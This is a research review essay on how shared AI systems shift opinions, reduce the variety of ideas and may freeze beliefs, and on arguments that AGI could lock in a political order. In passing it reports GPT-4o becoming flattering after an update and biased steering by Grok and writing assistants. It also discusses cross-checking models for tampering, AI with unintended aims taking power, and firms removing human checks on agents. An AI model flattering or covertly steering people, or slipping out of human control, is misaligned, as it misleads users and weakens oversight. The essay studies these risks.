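The AI reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs than the human mediators did. The buyer cared most about the refund, at 57 points out of 100. The average seller gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to removing the buyer's review, so exchanging a refund for the review's removal gives both sides something they value. The evidence that the AI helped people find such deals was only marginally significant. The buyer in every dispute was also an AI, so the experiment can't show how two angry people would respond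 to the mediator.

The design of an AI system can matter as much as whether people use one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss controversial topics in small chat rooms and let them change rooms between rounds. When the AI suggested messages based only on the writer's own views, people remained about as sorted by opinion as before. When the suggestions also reflected the views of others in the room, the rooms became more mixed. Telling people to take others' views into account when writing had no detectable effect, perhaps because it is hard to do in the middle of an argument.

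An AI mediator can't help people who won't use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a public discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however many opinions the AI can process. Some critics also doubt that a mediator should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

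### One mediator in a thousand disputes

A small bias in a mediator matters more when many groups use the same one. Suppose a thousand committees each give away $100,000, and each has a human chair whose bias moves about 5.5% of the money towards or away from one charity. If the chairs' biases are independent, most of these effects cancel out, and the charity typically gains or loses about $174,000 of the total $100 million. If all the committees use one AI facilitator that moves 5.5% of the money away from the charity, the charity loses $5.5 million.

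A reader of Forethought's sketches objected that if one family of models handles some type of conflict badly, or favours certain positions, every negotiation tool built on it will do the same.

To address the related worry that the AI inside these tools might be untrustworthy, one author suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigating any disagreements. This would help if someone had tampered with one model or an update had gone wrong, as when one made GPT-4o too flattering. It would help much less with blind spots that old and new models share. Forethought's plan for arbitration includes appeals to humans and audits of a sample of decisions, which could catch more of these shared faults if the human reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's.

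### Better ideas, but more of the same ones

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites experiments in which AI help improved each person's work but made different people's work more alike. In one, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Some could get up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories as about 8% more novel than those by people without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another.

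In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed brainstorming experiments and found a much larger loss of variety. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure similarity.

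This variety matters most to someone who needs one excellent idea from many people. Suppose ten designers each have a 20% chance of a winning idea. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If AI raises each designer's chance to 30% but half the time gives all ten the same idea, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 64%. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a tool that each person has good reason to use can leave the group worse off.

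The loss of variety matters less for something like a thank-you letter, since nobody minds if it resembles a stranger's. It may also be partly avoidable. In the city-naming experiment, LLMs gave more varied answers when they had to list many options and choose one at random, and a brainstorming tool could use the same method.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI system can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text for one side. These participants wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

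Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same effect on other public issues, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect. A warning label on a shared assistant may therefore do little to reduce the effect of its bias.

Such a bias can arise in a product that many people already use. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audits a feature of the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains users' posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned pro-life. The researchers traced this to one part of the instructions that X gives the model.

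### How far chatbots move opinions, and for how long

Ordinary chatbots also change people's minds without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale for political issues and 1.3 points for questions about AI chatbots. Some of this movement is noise, because people rarely give the same answer twice.

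Hewitt and colleagues compared these shifts with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. The chatbots and the polls tended to move average opinion in the same direction. This is good evidence that the chatbots were mostly giving people relevant information, because deliberative polls are among the fairest known ways to change people's minds.

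The six models, each from a different company, had no significant overall difference in their effects, so someone who switches from one to another may be influenced in much the same way. The conversations didn't make people's opinions more alike. The spread of opinion on political issues rose slightly, by 0.11 points, which wasn't significantly different from the change among people who had talked about travel. In the deliberative polls, the spread had fallen by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31. That gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. A shared adviser can therefore move a population's average opinion without reducing disagreement.

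Chatbots have larger effects when they are told to persuade. The largest such experiment, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, had nearly 77,000 participants in the UK. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The effects lasted longer in some smaller experiments than in others. A chatbot instructed to move people towards the middle on American support for Ukraine reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points among 811 people, and the effect was still significant after a month. In another experiment, people talked to an AI that played either a member of their own side who disagreed with them or an opponent who agreed. This reduced polarisation too, but most of the effects disappeared within a month. *Beyond argumentation* reports that people took more moderate positions after an AI questioned them in the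 style of Socrates. The results after a month were mixed, and the change hardly spread to topics they hadn't discussed.

### Whether AI errors reach human forecasts

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so they can show whether people are picking up errors. Opinion surveys can't show this, because most political questions have no agreed answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used forecasting questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events.

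Spiro first had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together exactly. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle, but the correlation is much weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so an unexpected event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

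Suppose 40% of events happen, and two people independently guess the probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will still be correlated, because both are measured against the same outcomes. The variance of the outcomes is 0.24 and the variance of the guesses is 0.04, so the correlation is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86. As with the multiple-choice tests, what the result means depends on the baseline. The models may well share flaws, but a correlation of 0.77 can't establish that they do.

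Spiro then asked whether the human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They had, but that could be because both were getting closer to the truth. After accounting for this, the human forecast moved only 0.2 points towards the models' for every 10 points between the models' forecast and the earlier human one. The margin of error ran from −0.3 to 0.7, so the models may have had no influence.

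This result is weak evidence about forecasters today. Spiro compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only two months. The models in the study came out later, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead, since their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's forecasts.

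The study's last part compares the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points, and their errors followed a similar pattern across five topics. After the release, the similarity seemed to disappear, though that change could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned the shared errors from what people had written. If so, someone who asks an AI to check a forecast may get their own mistake back, stated with more confidence. The explanation is plausible, but five topics are too few to test it.

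### From one conversation to years of use

Almost all of these experiments measure the effect of an hour or less with an AI system. The long-run effect depends on how repeated conversations add up, which an experiment with a single conversation can't measure, even with a follow-up a month later. Suppose one conversation moves somebody's opinion by 3 points out of 100, and 40% of the change remains after a month. If each later conversation has the same effect, talking once a month eventually moves the person by 5 points, and talking once a week moves them by about 15. If the later conversations only repeat arguments the person has already heard, the total may never rise much above 3.

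People also change how they use a system. Some will learn where it tends to be wrong, as the Metaculus forecasters may have done with technology. Others will stop checking because it has usually been right. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reserve "delegation" for acting on an AI's answer with little checking or independent thought. Most studies measure whether people consult AI or say they would, so nobody knows how common delegation is. There is also almost no research on whether years of delegation make people worse at making their own decisions.

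Opinions also spread between people, but most experiments on persuasion treat each participant separately. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* presents a mathematical model in which a social network can amplify a small bias in an AI, because people influenced by the AI then influence others. An experiment comparing users with non-users would underestimate the AI's influence if the non-users had picked up the same opinions from their friends.

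A better test would give whole towns different assistants, or none, and follow them for several years. More than a billion people already use AI, so it will get harder every year to find towns without it to use as a comparison.

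## Models and usage data on AI freezing beliefs and values

No population has yet relied on AI advice for decades, so claims about its long-run effects depend on mathematical models and records of how people already use chatbots. Most of this research concerns a feedback loop in which an AI system learns what people believe and repeats it back to them, and the next version then learns from the same people.

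### How one piece of evidence gets counted twice

You eat at a new restaurant once and post a good review. An AI system learns from the review, and when you ask it where to take your parents, it answers that the place is well liked. You treat this as a second opinion, even though it came from your own review of one meal, so you recommend the restaurant more confidently. The next version of the AI then learns from that recommendation too.

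To avoid this, the AI would have to subtract whatever part of your opinion came from it, or you would have to subtract whatever part of its answer came from you. In practice neither happens. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also suggests that growing agreement among AI agents can feel like growing evidence, even if nobody has learned anything new. In an experiment it reports, people doing fact-based tasks changed their opinions fastest and furthest when most of the agents agreed.

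*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how this loop can freeze a belief. The paper calls the result lock-in, which here refers to fixed beliefs rather than an inability to leave a system.

In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 users estimate a fixed quantity, such as how well a medicine works. Each round, the AI and every user make one observation with some random error. Each user then combines their own observations with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own observations with the users' latest estimates. Confidence can be expressed as the number of observations an estimate seems to rest on. Trust is the fraction of someone else's confidence that you accept, so with a trust of 0.1 you treat a claim based on 50 observations as if it were based on 5.

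Let *a* be the AI's trust in each user and *u* each user's trust in the AI. After *t* rounds:

user's confidence = *t* + *u* × AI's confidence one round earlier

AI's confidence = *t* + (*N* − 1) × *a* × user's confidence one round earlier

Putting the second line into the first gives:

user's confidence = observations + (*N* − 1) × *a* × *u* × user's confidence two rounds earlier

Every two rounds, the loop multiplies old confidence by (*N* − 1)*au*. If this number is below 1, the old confidence fades and new observations continue to matter. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real observations arrive at a steady rate, so each new observation has less influence than the last and the belief stops changing. With 100 users, the number reaches 1 when trust is 0.1 in each direction, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

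| Trust in each direction | Confidence multiplied every two rounds by | User's confidence after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.25 | 27 observations |
| **0.1** | 1 | 120 observations |
| **0.2** | 4 | more than 1 million observations |

By then each user has made 20 observations, and the whole group, including the AI, has made 2,020. At a trust of 0.2, every user is as confident as if they had seen over a million. About three-quarters of the weight in their final belief comes from the first two rounds.

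Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right value. (The theorem as printed refers to each person's private average, which does approach the truth, but the proof concerns the belief that people form after listening to the AI.) The group can still settle very close to the right value. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2, the frozen estimate is typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single observation, because most of the early errors cancel out.

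The harm could be much larger if the early observers all made the same mistake, or if the truth changed later. For example, bacteria can become resistant to a medicine, and a group as confident as if it had seen a million successful treatments will barely change its mind after the first failures. The proof also assumes a quantity that people can measure, so it doesn't directly cover a question like whether to put family before career, where there may be no right answer for new observations to reveal.

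### Who has to trust whom

Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the formula that a system with a billion users must be far above the threshold. Their reason is that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. For example, a poll of 5 million people may influence you less than a private talk with five friends.

If the AI averages its users' views, each of 100 users gets a weight of 1/100. The loop then multiplies confidence by *u*, so beliefs freeze only if people trust the AI more than themselves, and adding users makes no difference. Whether beliefs freeze therefore depends on whether real training works more like adding or averaging, which the paper doesn't measure.

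Having some sceptical users may not be enough to prevent the freeze. When trust varies among users, whether beliefs freeze depends on the sum of *a* × *u* over all of them. Suppose 80 of 100 users give the AI almost no weight, while the other 20 each have a trust of 0.5 in it, and the AI's trust in each of them is 0.2. Those 20 alone bring the sum to 2. The sceptics' beliefs eventually freeze too, because even a thousandth of an exponentially growing confidence becomes enormous. This part of the model is hard to believe, since real people might well become suspicious of an adviser that grew a million times more certain without giving new reasons.

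The AI's sources of information also matter. In the model, the AI makes its own observations, but above the threshold they can't keep up with the confidence that the loop creates. Other sources help if they lead developers to give users' opinions less weight, which lowers *a*. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data would counteract the loop.

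An AI can shift its users' beliefs even if it learns nothing from them and so can't double-count those beliefs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested nine LLMs that edited people's posts with instructions to keep the meaning. The edits tended to make the posts more favourable to gun control, for instance, and less favourable to atheism. Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 50 out of 100, and an AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, so the first posts read as 53. In the paper's model, if people give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to the posts they read, the average opinion ends up at about 59. If they give each half the weight, it ends up at about 53.

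Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns by averaging. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence and gets no more. People then repeatedly average the opinions of those around them with the AI's output until everyone agrees. They judge the consensus by how close it is to the average of all the original evidence.

Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group. Without AI, the majority has two-thirds of the evidence but 78% of the influence on the final consensus, because its members mostly hear from one another. Training an AI with more than 80% of the weight on the majority makes the consensus worse, however separate the groups are. Giving extra weight to the minority can help, but it can also overcorrect.

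In this model, some choice of weights reliably improves learning across different societies only if the AI updates slowly enough. If it retrains too quickly on what people currently think, it keeps feeding the majority's excess influence back to everyone, and no choice of weights works. Separate systems that each learn from the people who know about one topic always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. No new evidence arrives in the model, so it can't be used to tell whether such evidence would break a bad consensus.

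### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with LLMs. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people whose opinions were taken from a Reddit debating forum. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, also played by the model. They were told it was an expert on the topic, but its opinions came from theirs.

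On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were close to 0.9.

The instructions probably account for part of this. Agents had to express their updated belief in fewer than ten words, take an unambiguous stance and avoid calling the issue complex, which made it hard to hold a middle position. The agents also never received new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether they would have ignored it.

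*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) finds that networks of LLM agents usually reach agreement, and that what they agree on depends little on their initial opinions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents at a time. Agents running on four of the eight models tested confidently adopted false claims, and how the agents were connected didn't explain the outcome. So Qiu's agents may have drifted towards a view the model already favoured, rather than amplifying one that was popular among them.

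Including people may keep a group more varied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. Networks of only AI agents lost diversity, while those that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

### Looking for a bend in a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share their chats. The data covered 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year.

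The researchers used an LLM to extract more than 5 million concepts, such as "climate change", and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they picked pairs of concepts that users had mentioned and found the smallest branch containing both. Larger branches give higher scores, from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, pairs that typically share a branch of 1,000 would score 0.5. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

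They then checked whether the trend changed slope on the day the website switched to a new version of a model. If diversity had been falling by 1 point a month and then began falling by 3, the new version might be responsible, because most other influences, such as a slow change in what people use chatbots for, wouldn't suddenly speed up that day.

Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but it rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three version changes the researchers could test. The result for the last GPT-3.5 version was fragile, since only two of six measures showed a statistically significant downward bend.

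Next, they followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed after a version switch, adjusting for the date, the user's language and other factors. The estimates showed a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure was not, with a *p*-value of 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if version changes had no effect. The two significant measures divide concepts into the same set of topics, so they do not independently confirm each other.

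Even a clear fall in this kind of diversity wouldn't show that people's values were becoming more alike, because the scores are based on which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. For example, two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention the same concept. A bend also wouldn't show that training on users' beliefs was the cause, because a new version can also be better at some tasks and so attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

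The people in the data may also have changed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Use changed about three times as much across the whole population as for individual users, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. They also found that WildChat has an unusually large share of expert users and identifies people only by scrambled IP addresses, so it is hard to follow one person over time. Changes in who used the website could therefore explain some of the overall trends, though they are a less plausible explanation for a bend on a particular day.

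*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering up to three years. These people asked about an increasingly wide range of topics. But the share of conversations in which they took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions also rose, from about 11% to almost 50%. Influence can evidently grow while topics become more varied, so topic diversity is a poor measure of whether AI is entrenching beliefs.

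A company with its own chatbot could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to a version trained on recent conversations or one that wasn't, then asking both groups what they believe.

### Assistants that remember who you were

People may be slow to change even if their assistants have nothing in common. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns only from its own user. Someone who grew up expecting a job for life, for example, may have told an assistant for years that security matters most. If employers then start to reward people who retrain and move, the assistant will still favour security for a while, which will make it harder for the user to adjust.

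In the model, *V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random exploration, each step changes them as follows:

*V*(next) = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*M*(next) = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates that picture.

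Suppose that conditions move by a constant amount *v* each step. In the long run, the user and the assistant's picture must also move by *v* each step, or the gaps between them would keep changing. The second equation then requires the assistant to trail the user by *v*/λ. In the first, experience pulls the user forward by *w* times the user's lag behind conditions, while the assistant pulls back by α*v*/λ. The difference must equal *v*, so

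lag = *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*

This matches the formula that Tomašev and colleagues derive. With their default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the lag is 0.08 with an assistant and 0.04 without one. Dividing by *v* gives the lag in steps, so a user with an assistant is 40 steps out of date instead of 20. The length of a step is arbitrary, but if it were a month, the assistant would add 20 months to the lag.

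| | Steps behind current conditions |
|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 20 |
| **Default assistant** | 40 |
| **Assistant pulls five times as hard** | 120 |
| **Assistant updates ten times as slowly** | 220 |
| **Assistant updates fully at each step** | 22 |

Friends make no difference to the average lag if everyone faces the same conditions, because the pulls between friends cancel out.

Users' values lag behind conditions here but keep changing at the same speed, so they don't freeze. After a sudden change, users without an assistant close half the gap in about 14 steps. With the default assistant it takes 25 steps, and with one that pulls five times as hard it takes 80. Tomašev and colleagues describe users with the strongest assistants as trapped after such a change, but that simulation ended 120 steps after the change. With the default values for everything else, about 37% of the gap would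 remain then, and their proof shows that it would eventually close. This is a much weaker result than permanent entrenchment, though a long delay could still do plenty of harm.

People might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back. The "trust trap" is that they have little reason to do so, because in the model they judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values:

probability of use = exp(−γ(*V* − *M*)²)

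With the default values, the gap between user and assistant is 0.02 and γ is 5, so people use their assistants 99.8% of the time, even though both are behind. If the assistant influences the user more strongly, the user falls further behind, but the gap between them stays at *v*/λ, so trust doesn't fall. A flattering assistant makes the problem worse by hiding the gap.

The trust trap can occur even when people use different models from different providers. A thousand people with a thousand different assistants could stay as different from one another as before, and each could still be held to their own past views. A diversity measure like the one used on WildChat wouldn't detect this. Switching to a competitor may not help much if users take their assistant's memory with them, because the new assistant starts with the same old information about them.

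Shared values can also come from the developer. Tomašev and colleagues extend the model to an assistant that mixes the user's values with a fixed set chosen by the developer. Suppose two groups never meet, and conditions favour values of +1 for one and −1 for the other. If the developer's values are set at 0 and the assistant weights them equally with the user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the model's default settings.

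Change slows further if conditions depend on people's values, for example because laws and workplaces follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions move towards the population's values at the same rate as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without AI. With the default assistants, it changes at a third of that speed.

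These results depend on a few doubtful modelling assumptions. The assistant's influence on people is the same however little they use it, so someone who stopped using it would still feel its full effect. The model has no births or deaths, although new generations account for much of social change. It also assumes that people's values should adapt to new conditions. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that if a society is abandoning human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values could protect those rights.

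The two kinds of model also give different results for update speed. In the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, a global AI that updates quickly makes learning less reliable, whereas in the model of personal assistants, fast updating does less harm. The results differ because the global system spreads one group's excess influence to everyone, while a personal assistant reflects only its own user. An assistant that combines a shared model with a personal memory may therefore have no single best update speed, which complicates proposals to make AI adapt faster.

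### Whether anyone keeps checking

In all these models, beliefs stay accurate only if fresh evidence keeps reaching people and influencing them. An assistant can interfere with both if people also rely on it for news. If half of what a user learns about current conditions comes from the assistant's picture of them, the formula puts the user 90 steps behind instead of 40, and 490 steps behind if the share is 90%.

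People also have less reason to check for themselves when copying is easy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described the problem in 1988. Suppose knowing the best way to do something is worth 10, and finding it out yourself takes effort worth 4, leaving you with 6. If copying takes no effort and copied knowledge is out of date 20% of the time, copiers get 8 on average. More people therefore copy, fewer find out what has changed, and copied knowledge is out of date more often. This continues until it is out of date 40% of the time, when copiers also get 6 and everyone is as well off as if copying were impossible.

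*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates a population that can copy from an AI, which in turn learns the population's average, and finds the same problem. But *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that the problem goes away if people notice when the AI's advice has failed and find out the answer themselves. That is easy with a recipe or code, but much harder with advice about whether to have children, because people can't try both and compare.

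Developers can't supply the missing evidence just by cleaning up their training data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that models trained on text from other models get worse faster when one model dominates than when there are many. Filtering out AI-written text addresses that problem, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that it can't remove AI's influence from what people write themselves after years of taking its advice.

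How much people keep checking things for themselves depends partly on how much effort they save by stopping. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to common knowledge. If accurate AI advice makes them stop, common knowledge shrinks, and beyond some point a more accurate AI can leave everyone worse off. Common knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their own efforts when good advice is available. Kallel thinks the collapse is avoidable and calls for researchers to measure how sharply people reduce those efforts.

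## Arguments that an entrenched order could last for centuries

The models of belief loops and personal assistants leave out wars, revolutions and the deaths of rulers, which have ended many earlier orders. Some researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change and make persistent lock-in possible, where a feature of society stays fixed for centuries or longer. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so their argument is not about today's chatbots.

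### What ended earlier orders

*Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about contact with alien civilisations, notes that the lifetimes of past human civilisations roughly fit an exponential distribution with an average of 336 years. This implies that a civilisation's risk of collapse is about 0.3% a year, however old it is. At that rate, about 5% would last a thousand years and about one in 8 trillion would last ten thousand. *Contact Inequality* acknowledges that the sample is not representative, so these figures are only a rough guide.

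*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) models the rise and decline of fourteen empires and attributes the limits on their size to the growing burdens of administration, taxation, supply and coordination. Because all fourteen had already fallen, the study can't show how likely an empire is to last. But if the burden of coordination helped bring them down, AI that makes coordination easier could help a future empire survive. Standards can also outlast states, as when Europe kept Rome's calendar for more than a thousand years after the western empire fell.

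*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines why governments have fallen. Some were defeated in war, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was after 12 years. New technology can also weaken an established order, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism to spread. The evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

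| What ended past orders | How AGI might prevent it | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers died** | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that break | Copying software already works, but deaths may have mattered less than people assume |
| **New generations had new values** | Rulers could design AI successors that share theirs | Judgement, since developers can't yet do this reliably |
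| **Soldiers and officials disobeyed** | Automated forces would follow orders | History shows that disobedience matters, but obedient AI forces are a forecast |
| **Rivals won** | A world government, a binding treaty or strong defences | Judgement about politics and future weapons |
| **Inventions upset the balance of power** | Society would eventually have invented nearly everything | Judgement |

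### How an AI system could enforce a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world and wanted to keep its constitution forever could use AGI to enforce it. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, design all police and military AI to obey it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI forces would do.

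Storing the original AGI intact is the easy part of preserving an entrenched order. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with a 1% chance of a random error in any year, and every year the majority version replaces any copy that differs. The chance that six or more copies develop errors in the same year is about one in 2 billion. Over a million years, the chance of losing the original is less than one in 2,000.

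This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If a clever argument changes one copy's interpretation of the constitution, it may change the others' in the same way, and a vote among them would confirm the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction can't prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. They suggest giving fresh copies different summaries of each case and comparing their judgements. This may not be enough, because in experiments on LLMs, copies with different personas still behaved much alike.

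If the copies kept disagreeing, the institution could avoid the troublesome information, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift, but they don't claim that anybody will do it.

The plan also requires developers to give an AGI the aims they intend. OpenAI failed to do this with GPT-4o when an update made the model flatter people. A dominant government would find it easier than a company would, because it could ban competing systems and spend decades on testing. If nobody learns to control AGI, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended aims to rule, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

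### How a short hold on power could become a long one

A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If it could secure its power for ten years, it could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this strategy works depends on how quickly the government's risk of losing power falls.

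| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 70 years | Still in power after 10,230 years |
|---|---|---|
| **10% every decade** | 48% | Practically no chance |
| **10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last** | 73% | 35% |
| **10% in the first period, then half the previous risk in each longer period** | 83% | 81% |

In the last case, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. No government has shown that it can keep reducing its risk like this. The rough fit to an exponential distribution also suggests that older civilisations were no safer than young ones. MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't show that the future will be unstable, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles. He is right, but this doesn't show that society will settle.

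There is better evidence that some people would try to entrench an order. MacAskill cites religious persecution in Tudor England and Stalin's purges. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that an open society could lock itself in during any year, and one that does may never reopen. A 0.1% chance each year would add up to 63% over a thousand years and 99% over five thousand. But this assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall. A society that kept getting better at protecting its openness might never lock itself in, although its openness would then last too.

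MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A fall of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles which it will be, or a certainty that the odds will move from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His essay gives no calculation for the estimate, which is a personal judgement.

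### A stable world that nobody wants

An order can also last without anyone trying to preserve it. The existential catastrophes described in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) include a world in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". Ord groups such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them, and in one group nobody does. The writer Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anybody who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

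Milder forms of entrenchment have lasted for centuries. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, because even parents who disliked the custom feared that their daughters wouldn't find husbands without it. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families abandoned the custom by pledging together not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Like the conditional promises of the American railways, these pledges meant that nobody had to change alone.

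A pledge isn't enough if people gain by breaking it. Suppose a hundred firms can each gain 5 by letting their AI agents make decisions without human checks, but every firm that does so makes markets less stable and reduces each other firm's gain by 0.1. A firm does better by dropping the checks whatever the others do. If all of them drop the checks, each gains 5 and loses 9.9. They would all prefer to restore the checks, but each would be tempted to break an agreement to do so.

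This is the most direct way for shared AI systems to produce a lasting bad order without anyone seizing power. But such systems could also help people escape one. An AI go-between could ask firms privately whether they would restore the checks if the others did, and then verify that they had. The go-between would help only if its owner had no stake in the existing arrangement. How often societies fall into such traps, and whether AI would make them more or less common, are matters of judgement.

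### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers and governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

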